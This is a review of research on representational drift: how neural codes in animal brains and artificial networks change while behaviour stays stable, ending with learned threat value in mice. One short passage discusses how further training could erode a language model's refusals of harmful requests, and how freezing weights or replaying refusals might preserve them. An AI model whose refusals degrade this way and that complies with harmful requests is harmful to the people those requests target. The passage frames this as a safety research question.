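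Older monkey studies disagree as well. In *Emergence of a Stable Cortical Map for Neuroprosthetic Control* (2009), a small group of motor cortex units stayed extremely stable for days to weeks while two monkeys controlled a cursor with their neural activity. But *Representational drift without synaptic plasticity* cites findings that the preferred directions of macaque motor neurons change. In 2026, Lu and colleagues still described the question as unresolved.

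| Study | Animal and area | Same neurons followed | Period | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberti and colleagues | Zebra finch HVC | Yes, but cells may blend | 5 days | 40% of cells changed |
| Katlowitz and colleagues | Zebra finch HVC | Yes | Up to 57 days | 96% kept their number of bursts |
| Gallego and colleagues | Monkey sensorimotor cortex | No | Up to two years | Shared patterns matched after alignment |
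| Jensen and colleagues | Rat motor cortex and striatum | Yes | Weeks | Slow drift, partly linked to movement |
| *Conserved role of primary motor cortex in the control of prehension* | Mouse motor cortex | Yes | Over a month | Responses much more similar than chance |
| *Emergence of Task-Related Motor Cortical Dysfunction in Mice with Progressive Parkinsonism* | Mouse motor cortex | Yes | 6 weeks | 4–10% kept their category |

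### Why motor circuits may be steadier

van der Veldt and colleagues propose that each step away from sensory input or motor output adds drift, so that drift peaks in the hippocampus. This would make motor areas relatively stable, because they lie close to the muscles. The piriform cortex does not fit this pattern, since it drifts quickly despite being only two connections from the receptor cells in the nose. The motor cortex did not fit it either in Peters and colleagues' maze experiment, where it drifted about as fast as the other areas. The activity of motor neurons may have a stable relationship to a movement that the animal repeats precisely, even if their other activity drifts.

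The precision a behavior requires could also limit drift. Only a specific combination of muscle movements produces a finch's song, so the final motor commands can change in fewer ways without altering it. This constraint is weaker further upstream. Around 200 HVC neurons are active at each moment of the song, and in principle they could take over from one another without changing the output. They seem not to, which suggests that something besides the demands of the song keeps their activity stable.

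Constant practice might correct drift, much as daily exposure slowed it in the piriform cortex. But Katlowitz and colleagues contrast their stable songbird neurons with the parietal neurons of Driscoll's mice, which changed even though the mice had practiced the same maze for weeks. Practice is therefore not sufficient in every area. Researchers could test whether it is necessary by recording the same motor neurons before and after a long break from practice. People can still perform some skills after months without practice. If neural activity became less similar on the first attempt after the break but performance did not drop, that would be strong evidence that the skill does not require fixed neural activity.

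Stricter measurement of behavior explains part of the apparent difference between areas. Jensen and colleagues analyzed only each rat's most common style of movement, which made up 37–93% of trials across rats. Pooling all the styles would probably have made the neurons look less stable. In the bat recordings, the hippocampal code also looked steadier when researchers compared only similar flights. But tight control of speed and surroundings did not slow drift in the mouse hippocampus, so the difference between areas is probably partly real. Recording the hippocampus and motor cortex together during one closely measured movement would test this directly.

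Neurons can fire stably even when their synapses change. Motor cortex neurons gain and lose some spines even in adulthood, and Jensen and colleagues suggest that self-regulating processes may keep each neuron's activity the same despite such changes. They cite evidence that motor circuits can recover their activity and function after major disruption without further practice. Liberti and colleagues describe a similar recovery in songbirds. Damage to an area that sends input to HVC disrupted HVC's activity, and the pattern then returned, mainly overnight. A motor neuron that fires the same way for weeks could therefore be a fixed part of the circuit while its own response depends on continual maintenance.

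## Artificial networks that change inside while their output stays the same

No experiment can yet follow every synapse in a circuit that keeps its activity steady. Researchers can do the equivalent in an artificial neural network, a program made of simple units joined by connections, each with a numerical weight that corresponds to synaptic strength. Because every weight is known, they can work out exactly which internal changes leave the output unchanged and test possible causes of drift one at a time.

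### Many weights, one output

Consider a network with one hidden layer, a layer of units between the input and the output. If **x** is the list of input values and W₁ the table of input weights, the hidden activity is **h** = W₁**x**. The readout weights W₂ turn this activity into the output:

**y** = W₂W₁**x**.

For any matrix G that has an inverse, G⁻¹, replacing W₁ with GW₁ and W₂ with W₂G⁻¹ leaves the network's output unchanged for every input, because the two changes cancel. In the example below, G = [1 1; 0 1], where the semicolon separates the rows, and the input is (3, 1).

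| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Input weights | [1 0; 0 2] | [1 2; 0 2] |
| Readout weights | [1 1; 1 0] | [1 0; 1 −1] |
| Hidden activity | (3, 2) | (5, 2) |
| Output | (5, 3) | (5, 3) |

The output is the same even though the hidden code has changed. A downstream area that kept using the old readout weights would get (7, 5) instead of (5, 3).

The solution manifold is the set of all weight settings with which a network computes the same function. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) works out the whole manifold for two-layer linear networks that fit their training data as well as possible. Changes of the kind shown above cover all of it only if the input and output have the same number of dimensions and the task uses every one of them. Otherwise, the weights can also change in other ways. For example, weights that matter only for inputs that never occur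 can take any value.

Braun and colleagues then moved a network at random along its manifold. The output stayed the same, but a decoder fitted to the first hidden code quickly became inaccurate. A decoder's failure on recordings from an animal is therefore not by itself evidence that the circuit's computation has changed.

Some moves along the manifold also change how similar the codes for different inputs are. In the example, the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) first produce the hidden patterns (1, 0) and (0, 2), which are at right angles. After the move, they produce (1, 0) and (2, 2), which are 45 degrees apart. If G had been a rotation, the patterns would have stayed at right angles. Both kinds of change seem to occur in the brain. The relations between the codes for different places persisted despite drift in Peters and colleagues' recordings from mouse cortex, while the relations between the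 codes for different odors changed in Schoonover and colleagues' recordings from the piriform cortex.

According to Braun and colleagues, noise in the weights favors solutions that keep the relations between hidden patterns fixed. The error this noise adds grows with the sum of the squared hidden activity and squared readout weights. For the two inputs above, this sum is 5 + 3 = 8 before the change and 9 + 3 = 12 after it, so equal noise in every weight would add about 50% more error after the change than before. The solutions with the smallest sum differ only by rotations and reflections, so the relations are the same in all of them. If something in the brain selects for tolerance to noisy synapses, these relations should be stable, and the piriform cortex is an exception that needs explaining.

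Networks with nonlinear units can also change internally while their output stays the same, though nobody has worked out all the ways they can do so. Braun and colleagues trained a network with 1,024 hidden units to recognize handwritten digits. They then changed its hidden activity so that the patterns for 1,024 images together formed a picture of two elephants, without changing the label the network gave to any training image.

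### Noise in continued learning

Redundancy allows a network to drift along its manifold. One possible cause of this movement is random error in the synaptic changes that learning produces. *Coordinated drift of receptive fields in Hebbian/anti-Hebbian network models* (Qin, Farashahi and colleagues, 2023) studies a network that learns to give similar outputs to similar inputs. Its input connections follow a Hebbian rule, which strengthens connections between units that are active together. Output units that are often active together also come to inhibit each other, which keeps them from all responding to the same thing.

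The researchers added a small random amount to every weight change. Long after the network had learned its task, the output for each input kept wandering. But the outputs moved together, like a rigid body turning at random, so the similarities between them hardly changed. In the linear version of the network, the speed of this rotation was approximately

D ≈ (ησ²/4) Σ 1/λᵢ²,

where η is the learning rate (the size of each learning step), σ² is the variance of the noise, and λᵢ is the variance of the inputs along the *i*th of their main directions. In one simulation these variances were 4.5, 3.5 and 1, so the third direction contributed 88% of the sum. The model therefore predicts that codes drift fastest for features that vary little.

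When the inputs were positions on a ring, each output unit responded around one preferred position, much as a place cell does. These preferred positions drifted over time. Units also fell silent and later became active again, while the share of active units stayed constant. Strongly tuned units drifted more slowly than weakly tuned ones. The preferred positions stayed more evenly spaced than they would have if each had drifted independently.

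Qin and colleagues report the same coordination in experimental data, which is evidence against models in which each cell drifts independently. It is weaker evidence for synaptic noise in particular. Zavatone-Veth, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025) point out in *Summary statistics of learning link changing neural representations to behavior* that many models of drift preserve the similarities between population responses, so finding them preserved does little to distinguish between the models.

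A network can also drift without added noise because it learns from one example at a time. Pashakhanloo and Koulakov (2023), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network*, trained a linear network to reproduce its input. They used stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights after each example in the direction that most reduces the error. Their learning rule also included weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly and so prevents the network from reproducing its inputs perfectly. Examples therefore keep changing the weights slightly after training has succeeded.

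If a nudge takes the weights off the solution manifold, the average error rises and later examples push them back. Movement along the manifold costs nothing, so it accumulates as a random walk. In this network, examples push the weights along the manifold only while they are slightly off it, which makes drift very sensitive to the learning rate. For random inputs with *n* dimensions and weight decay of strength γ, its rate is

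D = η³γ⁴(n − 1)(n + 2) / 16(1 − γ).

Doubling the learning rate makes drift eight times as fast, and removing weight decay stops it.

The theory also predicts slower drift for frequent stimuli, as Schoonover and colleagues found for odors. If one stimulus makes up half of all presentations, its diffusion rate is 46% of the rate for the others. Distance in a random walk grows with the square root of this rate, so its code typically rotates about two thirds as far. In the mice, the code for an odor presented daily rotated less than half as far as the codes for unfamiliar odors. The predicted effect is in the right direction but too small. A test odor probably accounted for far less than half of what the mice smelled, and at a share of 5% the predicted difference in distance is only about 3%.

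Drift caused by random examples should differ from drift caused by noisy synapses in two ways. In Pashakhanloo and Koulakov's network, random examples rotate the code only among the directions of activity it already uses, whereas synaptic noise also moves it into unused ones. Drift from examples also requires experience, while noisy synapses could change a code without it. Both kinds of drift may occur in the hippocampus, where Geva and colleagues found that time and experience had separate effects.

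### Inputs that the network learns to ignore

Animals constantly encounter sights and smells that have no bearing on what they are doing. Pashakhanloo (2025), in *Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations*, found that such inputs can make the code for relevant stimuli drift, even in a network that has learned to filter them out. The reason is clearest in a one-layer network with a Hebbian rule that learns to represent only the most variable part of its input. Once it has learned this, each new example changes the weights by

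ΔW = ηW**x**ᵣ**x**ᵢᵀ,

where **x**ᵣ is the relevant part of the input and **x**ᵢ is the part that the network ignores. If either part is missing, the product is zero and nothing changes. When both are present, the network briefly links them. Later examples remove the link, but the weights do not return to exactly where they were.

If all the relevant dimensions have a variance of 1 and all the irrelevant ones a small variance λ, the rate of drift is approximately

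D ≈ η³λ²(m − 1)(n − m)/8,

where *n* is the number of input dimensions and *m* is the number that the network represents. Doubling the variance of the irrelevant inputs makes drift four times as fast.

The formula predicts that as a network represents more of its input's dimensions, drift caused by irrelevant inputs rises and then falls. The code can rotate in more directions, but fewer irrelevant inputs remain to disturb it. For an input with 20 dimensions, the product (m − 1)(n − m) is 18 if the network represents 2 of them, 90 if it represents 10, and zero if it represents all 20. Drift caused by synaptic noise only rises, in proportion to m − 1. Pashakhanloo found the same rise and fall in networks trained on images of handwritten digits, and the pattern faded as he added synaptic noise. Synaptic noise also makes a code drift equally in all the available directions, whereas irrelevant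 inputs generally do not.

Pashakhanloo knew of no experiment that had tested how irrelevant stimuli affect drift in animals. He suggested tasks in which an animal must detect one odor among distractors, because researchers can control the number of distractors. One existing result counts against such an effect in the hippocampus. Place cells did not detectably drift more slowly when Jason Climer's team controlled what mice smelled and heard, though irrelevant signals from within the body remained.

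### Slow movement toward sparser solutions

In the models so far, a network that has finished learning drifts without bias toward any part of its manifold of solutions. Ratzon, Derdikman and Barak (2024) argue in *Representational drift as a result of implicit regularization* that noise first pushes the network toward solutions that tolerate noise better.

They illustrate this with a network that has only two weights, *x* and *y*, and an error of (xy)². The error is zero whenever *y* is zero, whatever the value of *x*. Suppose *x* is 3 and noise moves *y* to 0.1. Gradient descent then reduces *y* in proportion to 2x²y = 1.8 and *x* in proportion to 2xy² = 0.06, so it quickly corrects *y* but also makes *x* slightly smaller. If noise moves *y* to −0.1 instead, the correction to *y* reverses, but *x* still gets smaller. As *x* shrinks over many such corrections, the same disturbance to *y*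 produces a smaller error. For a disturbance of 0.1, the error falls from 0.09 at *x* = 3 to 0.01 at *x* = 1.

A larger network can tolerate noise by having many silent units. A unit whose input is well below its firing threshold stays silent when its weights change a little, so the noise doesn't reach the output. Ratzon and colleagues trained a network to predict what a simulated animal would see next as it moved along a corridor. Many hidden units came to respond at particular places. The prediction error soon stopped falling, but over a much longer period, more and more units fell silent and the rest became more informative about position.

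The researchers divide the process into three overlapping phases. In the first, performance improves quickly. In the second, performance is steady but activity becomes sparser. In the third, the number of active units is also steady, and only their tuning continues to change. Nearly all of 1,151 simulations with various tasks and learning rules showed fast learning followed by slow, directed change. Networks trained by gradient descent without noise stopped changing once learning was complete. When Ratzon and colleagues ran Qin and colleagues' published code, they found that activity also became sparser there, before the steady drift described in the original study.

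Drift is predicted to have a direction early on but not later. Ratzon and colleagues compared this prediction with CA1 recordings from five earlier experiments. In three of them, rats or mice started in an unfamiliar environment and returned to it over 8–11 days. The number of active cells, or the share that were place cells, fell by roughly 3–5% of its initial value per day, while the information that each cell carried about position rose by 5–9%. A fourth experiment found similar trends within 200 minutes in mice that had known the track for 3–5 days. In the fifth, by Geva and colleagues, the mice had 6–9 days to get used to the track before recording began, and both measures stayed constant.

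This pattern fits the three phases, but other explanations are possible. In the three experiments that began in a new place, the animals may still have been learning about the place or losing interest in it when their neural activity became sparser. The fourth experiment avoids part of this problem, though fatigue from 200 minutes of running could also have affected activity. A stronger test would follow the same animals from their first visit until the number of active cells levels off, then check whether tuning keeps changing.

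The effect also depends on the kind of noise. Ratzon and colleagues found that far fewer units fell silent when they added noise to the correct answers instead of the weights. *The geometry of representational drift in natural and artificial neural networks* (2022) compared several kinds of noise in image-recognition networks with recordings from the mouse visual cortex. In the mice, activity changed most along the directions in which it already varied most, and the most active neurons tended to become less active. Dropout, a training method that silences randomly chosen units, matched these patterns most closely. Neurons that sometimes fail to respond could have a similar effect in the brain, but the similar geometry doesn't establish that they do.

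### Random change countered by Hebbian learning

In Qin and colleagues' model, noise enters through learning. Synapses also change without learning, and Hebbian learning might limit that change. Eppler, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Representational drift reflects ongoing balancing of stochastic changes by Hebbian learning*, looked for signs of both processes in the auditory cortex of mice.

They measured two kinds of correlation between pairs of neurons. The signal correlation is high if both neurons respond to the same sounds. The noise correlation is high if their activity rises and falls together even when the sound stays the same, which suggests that they are connected or share inputs. *What memory has to balance*, an article from Eppler's institute, CRM, reports that signal correlations on one day predicted noise correlations a few days later, but not the other way around.

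Hebbian learning would produce this order of events. Neurons that respond to the same sound are active together, so the connections between them grow stronger, and later they fluctuate together. Eppler told CRM that his team had expected the opposite, with the network's connections stabilizing its activity. Simple linear models reproduced the timing only if they combined Hebbian learning with random changes in the inputs or connections.

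*Sensory experience steers representational drift in mouse visual cortex* describes an experiment that supports the same conclusion. Mice wore goggles with cylindrical lenses that limited what they saw to a narrow range of orientations. The goggles biased the direction in which neurons' preferred orientations drifted but did not change how far they drifted. If visual experience were the main source of drift, the goggles might be expected to change the amount as well. In the researchers' model, most of the drift comes from unstable synapses. Hebbian learning normally pulls preferred orientations back, and when the mouse wears goggles, it pulls them toward the orientations the mouse now sees.

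Neither study measured synapses directly, so both infer random synaptic change from models that fit the data. Blocking Hebbian plasticity while recording the same neurons would be a more direct test. The code should then change faster if learning restrains drift, or more slowly if drift comes from noise in learning, as Pashakhanloo and Koulakov propose.

### Drift with fixed synapses

*Representational drift without synaptic plasticity* proposes that much drift requires no synaptic change, only slow changes in how easily neurons fire. Such a change would make an isolated neuron's responses stronger or weaker without altering what it responds to most, but it can alter that too in a network whose neurons inhibit each other.

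The study shows this with six neurons that respond to different directions. If the neuron that prefers 180 degrees becomes less excitable, it fires less and therefore inhibits its neighbors less, especially for inputs near 180 degrees. The neighbors then respond more strongly to those inputs, and their preferred directions shift toward 180 degrees. Together the neurons still track the input, with slightly larger errors. The same readout still works because each spike contributes to it exactly as before.

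A larger simulation, in which 2,592 neurons encoded small images, reproduced several experimental findings. Neurons dropped in and out of the code about as often as in mouse parietal cortex, and activity patterns grew less similar at about the rate seen in the olfactory cortex. Decoders fitted to one day's activity were much less accurate on later days, because they relied on each neuron's preference on the day of fitting. Decoders fitted to many days recovered much of the lost accuracy.

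The account predicts a limit on how far a neuron's preference can move, because the neuron's unchanged synapses hold it in place. When the researchers simulated noisy synapses instead, preferences eventually spread over all directions. Recordings from monkey motor cortex and mouse visual cortex show limited shifts, and Marks and Goard found that preferred orientations hardly moved over several weeks. But noisy synapses also produce small shifts at first, so researchers would have to show that the shifts stop growing to tell the two explanations apart.

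The decoding results are mixed. In the parietal cortex, Rule and colleagues found a single decoder that worked fairly well across all sessions, as this account requires. In the piriform cortex, Schoonover and colleagues got no improvement from fitting a decoder to several earlier days, which suggests that changes in excitability alone cannot explain drift there. Where the account holds, it supports the fixed-parts view, because only the activity changes and the synapses and readout stay the same.

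### Learning new tasks without losing old ones

The models above learn one task and then drift, but an animal keeps learning, and each new task could disturb its code for an old one. Van der Veldt and colleagues propose that in deep artificial networks, drift is compatible only with methods that prevent forgetting without explicitly blocking weight changes. Si and Qin (2026) tested this idea in *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift* by training an image-recognition network on a series of classification tasks. After each task, they showed the network the same images from the first task and measured how much its code for them had changed.

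When the researchers took no precautions, the network learned each new task and rapidly lost the earlier ones. They compared three ways to prevent this:

- **Anchoring the weights.** A penalty discouraged changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. The code for the old images hardly changed, but the network learned later tasks poorly.
- **Preserving the outputs.** The network had to keep giving similar outputs while its weights remained free to change. It retained earlier tasks better than with no precautions, and its code drifted at an intermediate rate.
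- **Replay.** The researchers mixed stored examples from earlier tasks into the new training. The network retained the old tasks best and learned the new ones, while its code for the old images drifted further with each new task.

Replay had the same effect in a recurrent network (one whose units feed back on one another) that learned 18 cognitive tasks in turn. Its accuracy on earlier tasks almost always stayed at 95% or higher. Yet after 17 further tasks, its activity over the course of a trial correlated at only 0.59 with the original activity. The timing of individual units' responses changed most (0.43) and their average activity least (0.63).

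The three methods differed in how well the network learned, so comparing them cannot show how drift affects learning. Si and Qin therefore modified the replay method by penalizing changes to the first task's code. A stronger penalty reduced drift and made the network worse at learning new tasks, but did not change its accuracy on the first task. Drift may have helped the network learn, or it may have been an unavoidable side effect of the weight changes that new tasks required.

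These networks resemble the brain only in part. Their later processing stages drifted more than their early ones, whereas Deitch and colleagues found the reverse when they compared two areas of the mouse visual cortex. Learning new tasks also made the networks' code for the old task drift more, but Elyasaf, Rubin and Ziv found that mice's code for a familiar environment drifted less when the mice had new experiences away from it. It is therefore doubtful that new learning explains most of the drift in CA1, though it could matter more elsewhere.

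### Frozen weights and language models

A network's performance can deteriorate even when some of its weights stay fixed. *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* (2024) simulated a network whose hidden weights kept changing at random after it had learned a task. While learning continued, the readout weights adjusted to these changes and the error stayed low. When the researchers froze the readout and stopped the learning signal, performance deteriorated.

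An adjustable readout needs something to guide its changes. In Godin and Thivierge's (2026) *Manifold-constrained plasticity enables stable learning in recurrent neural circuits*, a simulated readout followed shifting activity by tracking the activity's main directions and learning only along those. This required smaller weight changes than learning from all the activity at once, but the readout still had to compare its output with the correct output.

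The same reasoning applies to language models, which are large networks trained to produce text. Developers train them to decline harmful requests and may later train them further on unrelated material. If a developer froze the weights that seemed to produce these refusals, further training could still change the signals that reach those weights or how later layers use their output. The model might then start to comply with requests it used to decline.

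Mixing examples of declined requests into the further training would be a form of replay, which would let every weight change while repeatedly correcting the behavior. Si and Qin's results make this look more promising than anchoring weights, but their networks classified images and performed simple cognitive tasks. Replay might also protect the behavior only for requests that resemble the stored examples.

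A direct comparison would give copies of one model the same further training, but freeze the weights relevant to the original behavior in one copy and rehearse that behavior in another. Researchers would then test both copies on harmful requests that neither had seen. For a fair comparison, the copies would need to have learned the new material equally well, since a model that barely changes will also keep its old behavior.

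## Learned value, and whether stability lies in fixed parts or maintained function

A developer can preserve an artificial neural network's behavior by freezing its weights or by rehearsing the behavior while the weights change. Researchers have to find out whether animal brains do either. The closest evidence to human values comes from recordings of learned value, such as a mouse's fear of a tone previously paired with a shock.

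### A learned threat over thirty days

Normandin, Ogallar and colleagues (2026), in *Complementary stable and dynamic prelimbic ensembles encode learned threat value*, followed neurons in the prelimbic cortex, part of the mouse's medial prefrontal cortex. In earlier work they cite, animals froze about equally to threatening and safe cues when researchers briefly silenced this area during training.

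In a single session, the mice heard two tones ten times each. One tone always ended with a mild foot shock, and the other never did. For 27 mice, the shock tone was 15 kHz and the safe tone was 3 kHz. For another 22, the tones were swapped. Thirteen control mice heard both tones without shocks. After 1, 15 and 30 days, the researchers put the mice in a different box and played both tones and two new ones, 7 and 11 kHz, without shocks. They measured how much the mice froze, and imaged neurons in 18 of them.

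Reversing the tones can separate responses to pitch from responses to learned threat. Neurons that respond only to pitch should behave the same way in both groups, while those that respond to learned threat should show opposite patterns.

In both groups, the mice froze more to the shock tone than to the safe tone on all three test days. How far their fear spread to the new tones depended on the distance in octaves, or doublings of frequency. Both shock tones were 4 kHz from the nearest new tone, but 11 and 15 kHz are about 0.45 octaves apart, while 3 and 7 kHz are about 1.22 octaves apart. Mice that had learned to fear 15 kHz kept freezing to 11 kHz for the whole month, whereas those that had learned to fear 3 kHz froze less to 7 kHz from the first test on.

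Most neurons were active in only one or two of the three tests. This turnover was about the same in the control mice, except that they had a larger share of neurons active in only one session on day 30, so learning a threat did little to steady the population. Yet in the trained mice, the average response of tone-excited neurons remained strongest for the shock tone and weaker for tones further from it, so the gradient ran in opposite directions in the two trained groups, while it was flat in the controls.

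The gradient did not appear in all neurons at the same time. The table covers neurons in the trained mice that tones excited.

| When the neurons were active | Day 1 | Day 15 | Day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| During training and in every test | Gradient | Gradient | Gradient |
| From a later session through day 30 | No gradient | Gradient | Gradient |
| In one test only | No gradient | Gradient | Gradient |

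On day 1, only the neurons that had been active since training showed the gradient. Two weeks later, even neurons that were active in only one test showed it. These neurons may have received information about the threat from the persistent neurons or from another brain area. They could also have acquired it during the tests, which gave the mice further chances to learn about the tones.

Normandin and colleagues also sorted the neurons by how they responded to the four tones. "Graded" neurons responded to all four, in proportion to how threatening each one was, and existed only in trained mice. The main groups of graded neurons that tones excited kept this response pattern more often than chance between every pair of test days. Other neurons responded to a single tone. The controls had these too, so learning had not created them, but it changed how strongly they responded. Neurons tuned to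 11 or 15 kHz responded more in mice that had learned to fear 15 kHz. Neurons tuned to 3 kHz fit the pattern less well, because they responded more strongly than in controls whether 3 kHz was the shock tone or the safe one.

The graded neurons are the best candidates for a stable core that holds a learned value. They kept their response pattern more often than chance, but this does not mean that most of them kept it, and the comparison left out neurons detected in only one test. Matching errors are also possible. Between sessions, 99–100% of matched neurons had shifted by less than a typical neuron's diameter in the image, but software that matches neurons by position will mostly pair cells that are close together, even when they are different cells.

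### Separating threat from freezing

A mouse freezes more when it hears a more threatening tone, so a neuron that only followed freezing would also seem to encode threat. Reviewers raised this objection to an earlier version of the study, *Learned and inferred valence arise from interactions between stable and dynamic subnetworks*. In the final version, Normandin's team fitted a regression to each neuron's activity:

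a(t) = Σₖ βₖTₖ(t) + β_F F(t) + β_N N(t) + error.

a(t) is the neuron's activity at time t, Tₖ(t) marks when tone k is playing, F(t) is the probability that the mouse is freezing, and N(t) is the trial number. The researchers estimated F from a motion sensor on the mouse's head. The coefficient βₖ is the response to tone k that remains after accounting for freezing.

Suppose a neuron's activity is 2 whenever the mouse freezes and 0 otherwise. If the mouse freezes for 80% of the shock tone and 20% of the safe tone, the neuron's average activity is 1.6 during the shock tone and 0.4 during the safe tone, which looks like a response to threat. The regression would give β_F = 2 and a coefficient of zero for every tone.

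The method works only if freezing and the tones vary partly independently, and they did. The variance inflation factor, a standard measure of overlap between predictors, was about 1.1 for freezing, so the other predictors explained only about 9% of its variation (1 − 1/1.1 ≈ 0.09).

After the correction, the tone coefficients still rose toward the shock tone in both trained groups and were roughly flat in the controls. Freezing had a larger effect than the tones on only 4–7% of the graded neurons that tones excited. Normandin and colleagues also stress that tones generally had larger coefficients than freezing did. This is weaker evidence, because the same was true of excited neurons in the controls, for which no tone was threatening, so simply hearing a tone could produce the difference. The opposite gradients in the two trained groups are much harder to explain without learned threat.

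The journal's editors rated the evidence in the final version of Normandin and colleagues' paper "convincing". But freezing is only one part of fear, and the researchers could not exclude effects of vigilance, scanning or bodily arousal. The regression also assumes that activity changes in proportion to freezing, so it could miss a more complicated relationship.

Even if these neurons encode threat, the mouse's fear may not depend on them. Sajid, Zhou and Castro-Alamancos (2026) found in *Medial prefrontal cortex encodes but is not required to generate goal-directed actions* that animals could learn and perform actions to avoid a threat without medial prefrontal activity, although neurons there encoded some features of the task. This area may matter more for telling a threatening tone from a safe one than for avoiding a threat. To find out whether the graded neurons hold the memory, researchers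 would have to silence them selectively, which Normandin's team names as a next step.

### Reward and threat in other recordings

Recordings also show stable coding of reward value, though over shorter periods. In *A stable, distributed code for cue value in mouse cortex*, mice smelled six cues that predicted reward with different probabilities. Neurons in every sampled area, including olfactory and motor cortex, encoded the value of the cues, and prefrontal neurons kept their codes for the cues across days.

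Stability may also depend on where a neuron sends its signals. *Projection-specific Routing of Odor Information in the Olfactory Cortex* followed 87 neurons over three sessions in which mice learned to respond to some odors and not to others. Neurons that project to the medial prefrontal cortex encoded the learned meaning of the odors more stably than neurons that project back to the olfactory bulb. Schoonover and colleagues, who found rapid drift in the olfactory cortex, did not separate neurons by where they project, so their average could hide a more stable group. However, the newer comparison covers only seven mice over a few days.

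*Neuronal tuning to threat exposure remains stable in the mouse prefrontal cortex* reports stable responses to threat over nine days in six mice. Only about 40% of the neurons were active on all three imaging days, and the mice were responding to a present danger rather than to a cue they had learned to fear.

The amygdala, which is important for fear, may hold a more lasting record. *Anterior basolateral amygdala neurons comprise a remote fear memory engram* identifies neurons there as part of the engram for a fear learned long before. But the amygdala's population response can change in ways that are hard to predict from single neurons. Park and Paik (2018), in *A hierarchical neural network model for non-Hebbian dynamics of memory ensemble*, describe recordings by Grewe's team during fear training. The population's response to a tone came to resemble its response to the shock, even though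 neurons that received both signals tended to become less active. Those recordings don't cover how the fear is retained over weeks.

In the orbitofrontal cortex, which helps animals evaluate outcomes, the responses of single neurons change with the task. *Persistent representation of a prior schema in the orbitofrontal cortex* reports recordings from neurons there while rats learned conflicting rules about odors. The features a neuron responded to depended on the current rule, but a representation of the earlier rule persisted and made the new one easier to learn.

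Evidence from people is less detailed. *Primate ventral striatum maintains neural representations of the value of previously rewarded objects* found lasting signals of an object's value in the ventral striatum of both monkeys and people. In the human experiment, five days of learning produced no such signal in a neighboring region, the head of the caudate nucleus. Brain scans combine the activity of many neurons, so the human signal could look the same even if the neurons producing it had changed.

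### From a feared tone to a person's values

A mouse that freezes when it hears a 15 kHz tone has learned that one kind of sound is dangerous. Its fear extends to an 11 kHz tone because the two sound alike. Someone who values honesty can see that a misleading tax return and a false compliment raise the same issue, even though they share almost no sensory features. They can also weigh honesty against kindness.

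Reviewers of the threat study objected even to its original, more modest terms. One argued that the mice had shown sensory generalization rather than "inference", and that "valence" normally covers both good and bad, whereas these tones differed only in how threatening they were. The final version uses "threat value" instead.

These experiments can show how a brain keeps a simple evaluation for a month while many of its neurons change their activity. A person's values probably also draw on language, memories of particular events and habits of reasoning, each of which could be stable for a different reason.

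### The argument from replaced parts

The case against the fixed-parts view can be put in three steps:

1. The disposition stayed the same.
2. The parts that carried it were replaced.
3. So its stability does not lie in unchanged parts.

The first premise is only roughly true of the mice. Their fear of the shock tone lasted, but over the month they distinguished it more sharply from the other tones. A reviewer pointed out that fear normally spreads to more stimuli over time, so the sharpening probably came from the repeated tests. The order of the tones stayed the same, with the shock tone the most feared. Thirty days is also only about 3% of a mouse's three-year life.

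Part of a learned association can also survive after the behavior it produced has disappeared. When a reward stops following a cue, an animal stops responding to the cue, yet it often relearns the response much faster than it first learned it. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* reports that suppressing the orbitofrontal cortex can prevent this rapid relearning. *Distinct prelimbic cortex ensembles encode response execution and inhibition* (2025) suggests that the association may survive because different groups of neurons produce a response and inhibit it. To establish that a disposition has stayed the same, researchers would need to test it in several ways, including how fast the animal relearns it and how the animal responds to unfamiliar cases.

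The second premise is harder to establish, because turnover among recorded neurons doesn't show that the neurons holding the disposition have changed. A small group may have lasted, like the graded neurons or the long-lived cortical spines. A neuron that has fallen silent also still exists, and may have kept most of its connections.

A direct test is to interfere, after a delay, with the neurons that were active during learning. *Reactivation of encoding ensembles in the prelimbic cortex supports temporal associations* did this for two kinds of fear memory. Recall depended on the original prelimbic neurons when the memory linked an event to a cue that had already ended, but not when it linked a shock to the place where it happened. Long after learning, memory of the place was impaired by inhibiting neurons that had been active during a later recall, but not by inhibiting the original ones.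 This is some of the best evidence for the second premise, but only for one area and one kind of memory. The original neurons in the amygdala or elsewhere could still have been essential.

Even if both premises are true, the conclusion depends on what counts as a part. Suppose every neuron and spine behind a fear has changed, but the neurons that respond to the shock tone have always connected strongly to the neurons that trigger freezing. A defender of the fixed-parts view can say that this lasting arrangement is the fixed part, at a coarser level.

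The dispute could then become one about words. Researchers can keep it empirical by disturbing the arrangement slightly and observing what happens. An arrangement that the brain maintains should return to its earlier state, while one that persists only because little disrupts it should stay disturbed. For example, after researchers silenced inhibitory neurons in zebra finches, the birds' song broke down and then recovered. But returning to the old song, rather than to some other stable song, requires information about the old one, and something must have preserved that information while the song was disrupted.

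### Five accounts of what lasts

Mongillo and colleagues accept evidence that forming a memory changes the pattern of connections between neurons, but they object that this pattern keeps changing even when the animal is learning nothing. There are at least five possible replies, some of which can be combined.

The simplest explanation for stable behavior is that enough of the synapses altered by learning survive. Some cortical spines that form during learning last for months, and shrinking recently strengthened spines disrupts a new skill. Spine counts also miss most inhibitory synapses, which might be more stable. To test this explanation for learned threat, researchers could label the synapses that strengthened during training on neurons that respond in proportion to threat. If most of the labeled synapses were gone by day 30, but the neurons still responded this way and the mouse still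 needed them to tell the tones apart, that would be strong evidence against the explanation.

A memory could lie in how densely a group of neurons is connected rather than in which particular synapses connect them. Gallinaro, Gašparović and Rotter (2022) simulated this in *Homeostatic control of synaptic rewiring in recurrent networks*. In their model, each excitatory neuron loses connections when it fires above a target rate and grows new ones when it fires below it. Extra input pushes a group of neurons above the target, so they lose connections. When the input stops, they all fall below the target and grow new connections at the same time, which makes them likely to connect to one another.

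After eight rounds of stimulation, connectivity within the group roughly doubled, from about 0.10 to 0.21, while each neuron's total number of inputs stayed about the same. If these figures are the probability that one neuron connects to another, a group of 100 neurons would gain about 1,100 of its 9,900 possible one-way connections, so losing any one would hardly matter. Clusters of synapses that survive artificial hibernation may be a counterpart in the brain. The account would fail for a memory that remained intact after its neurons had lost both their denser connections and every other distinctive arrangement.

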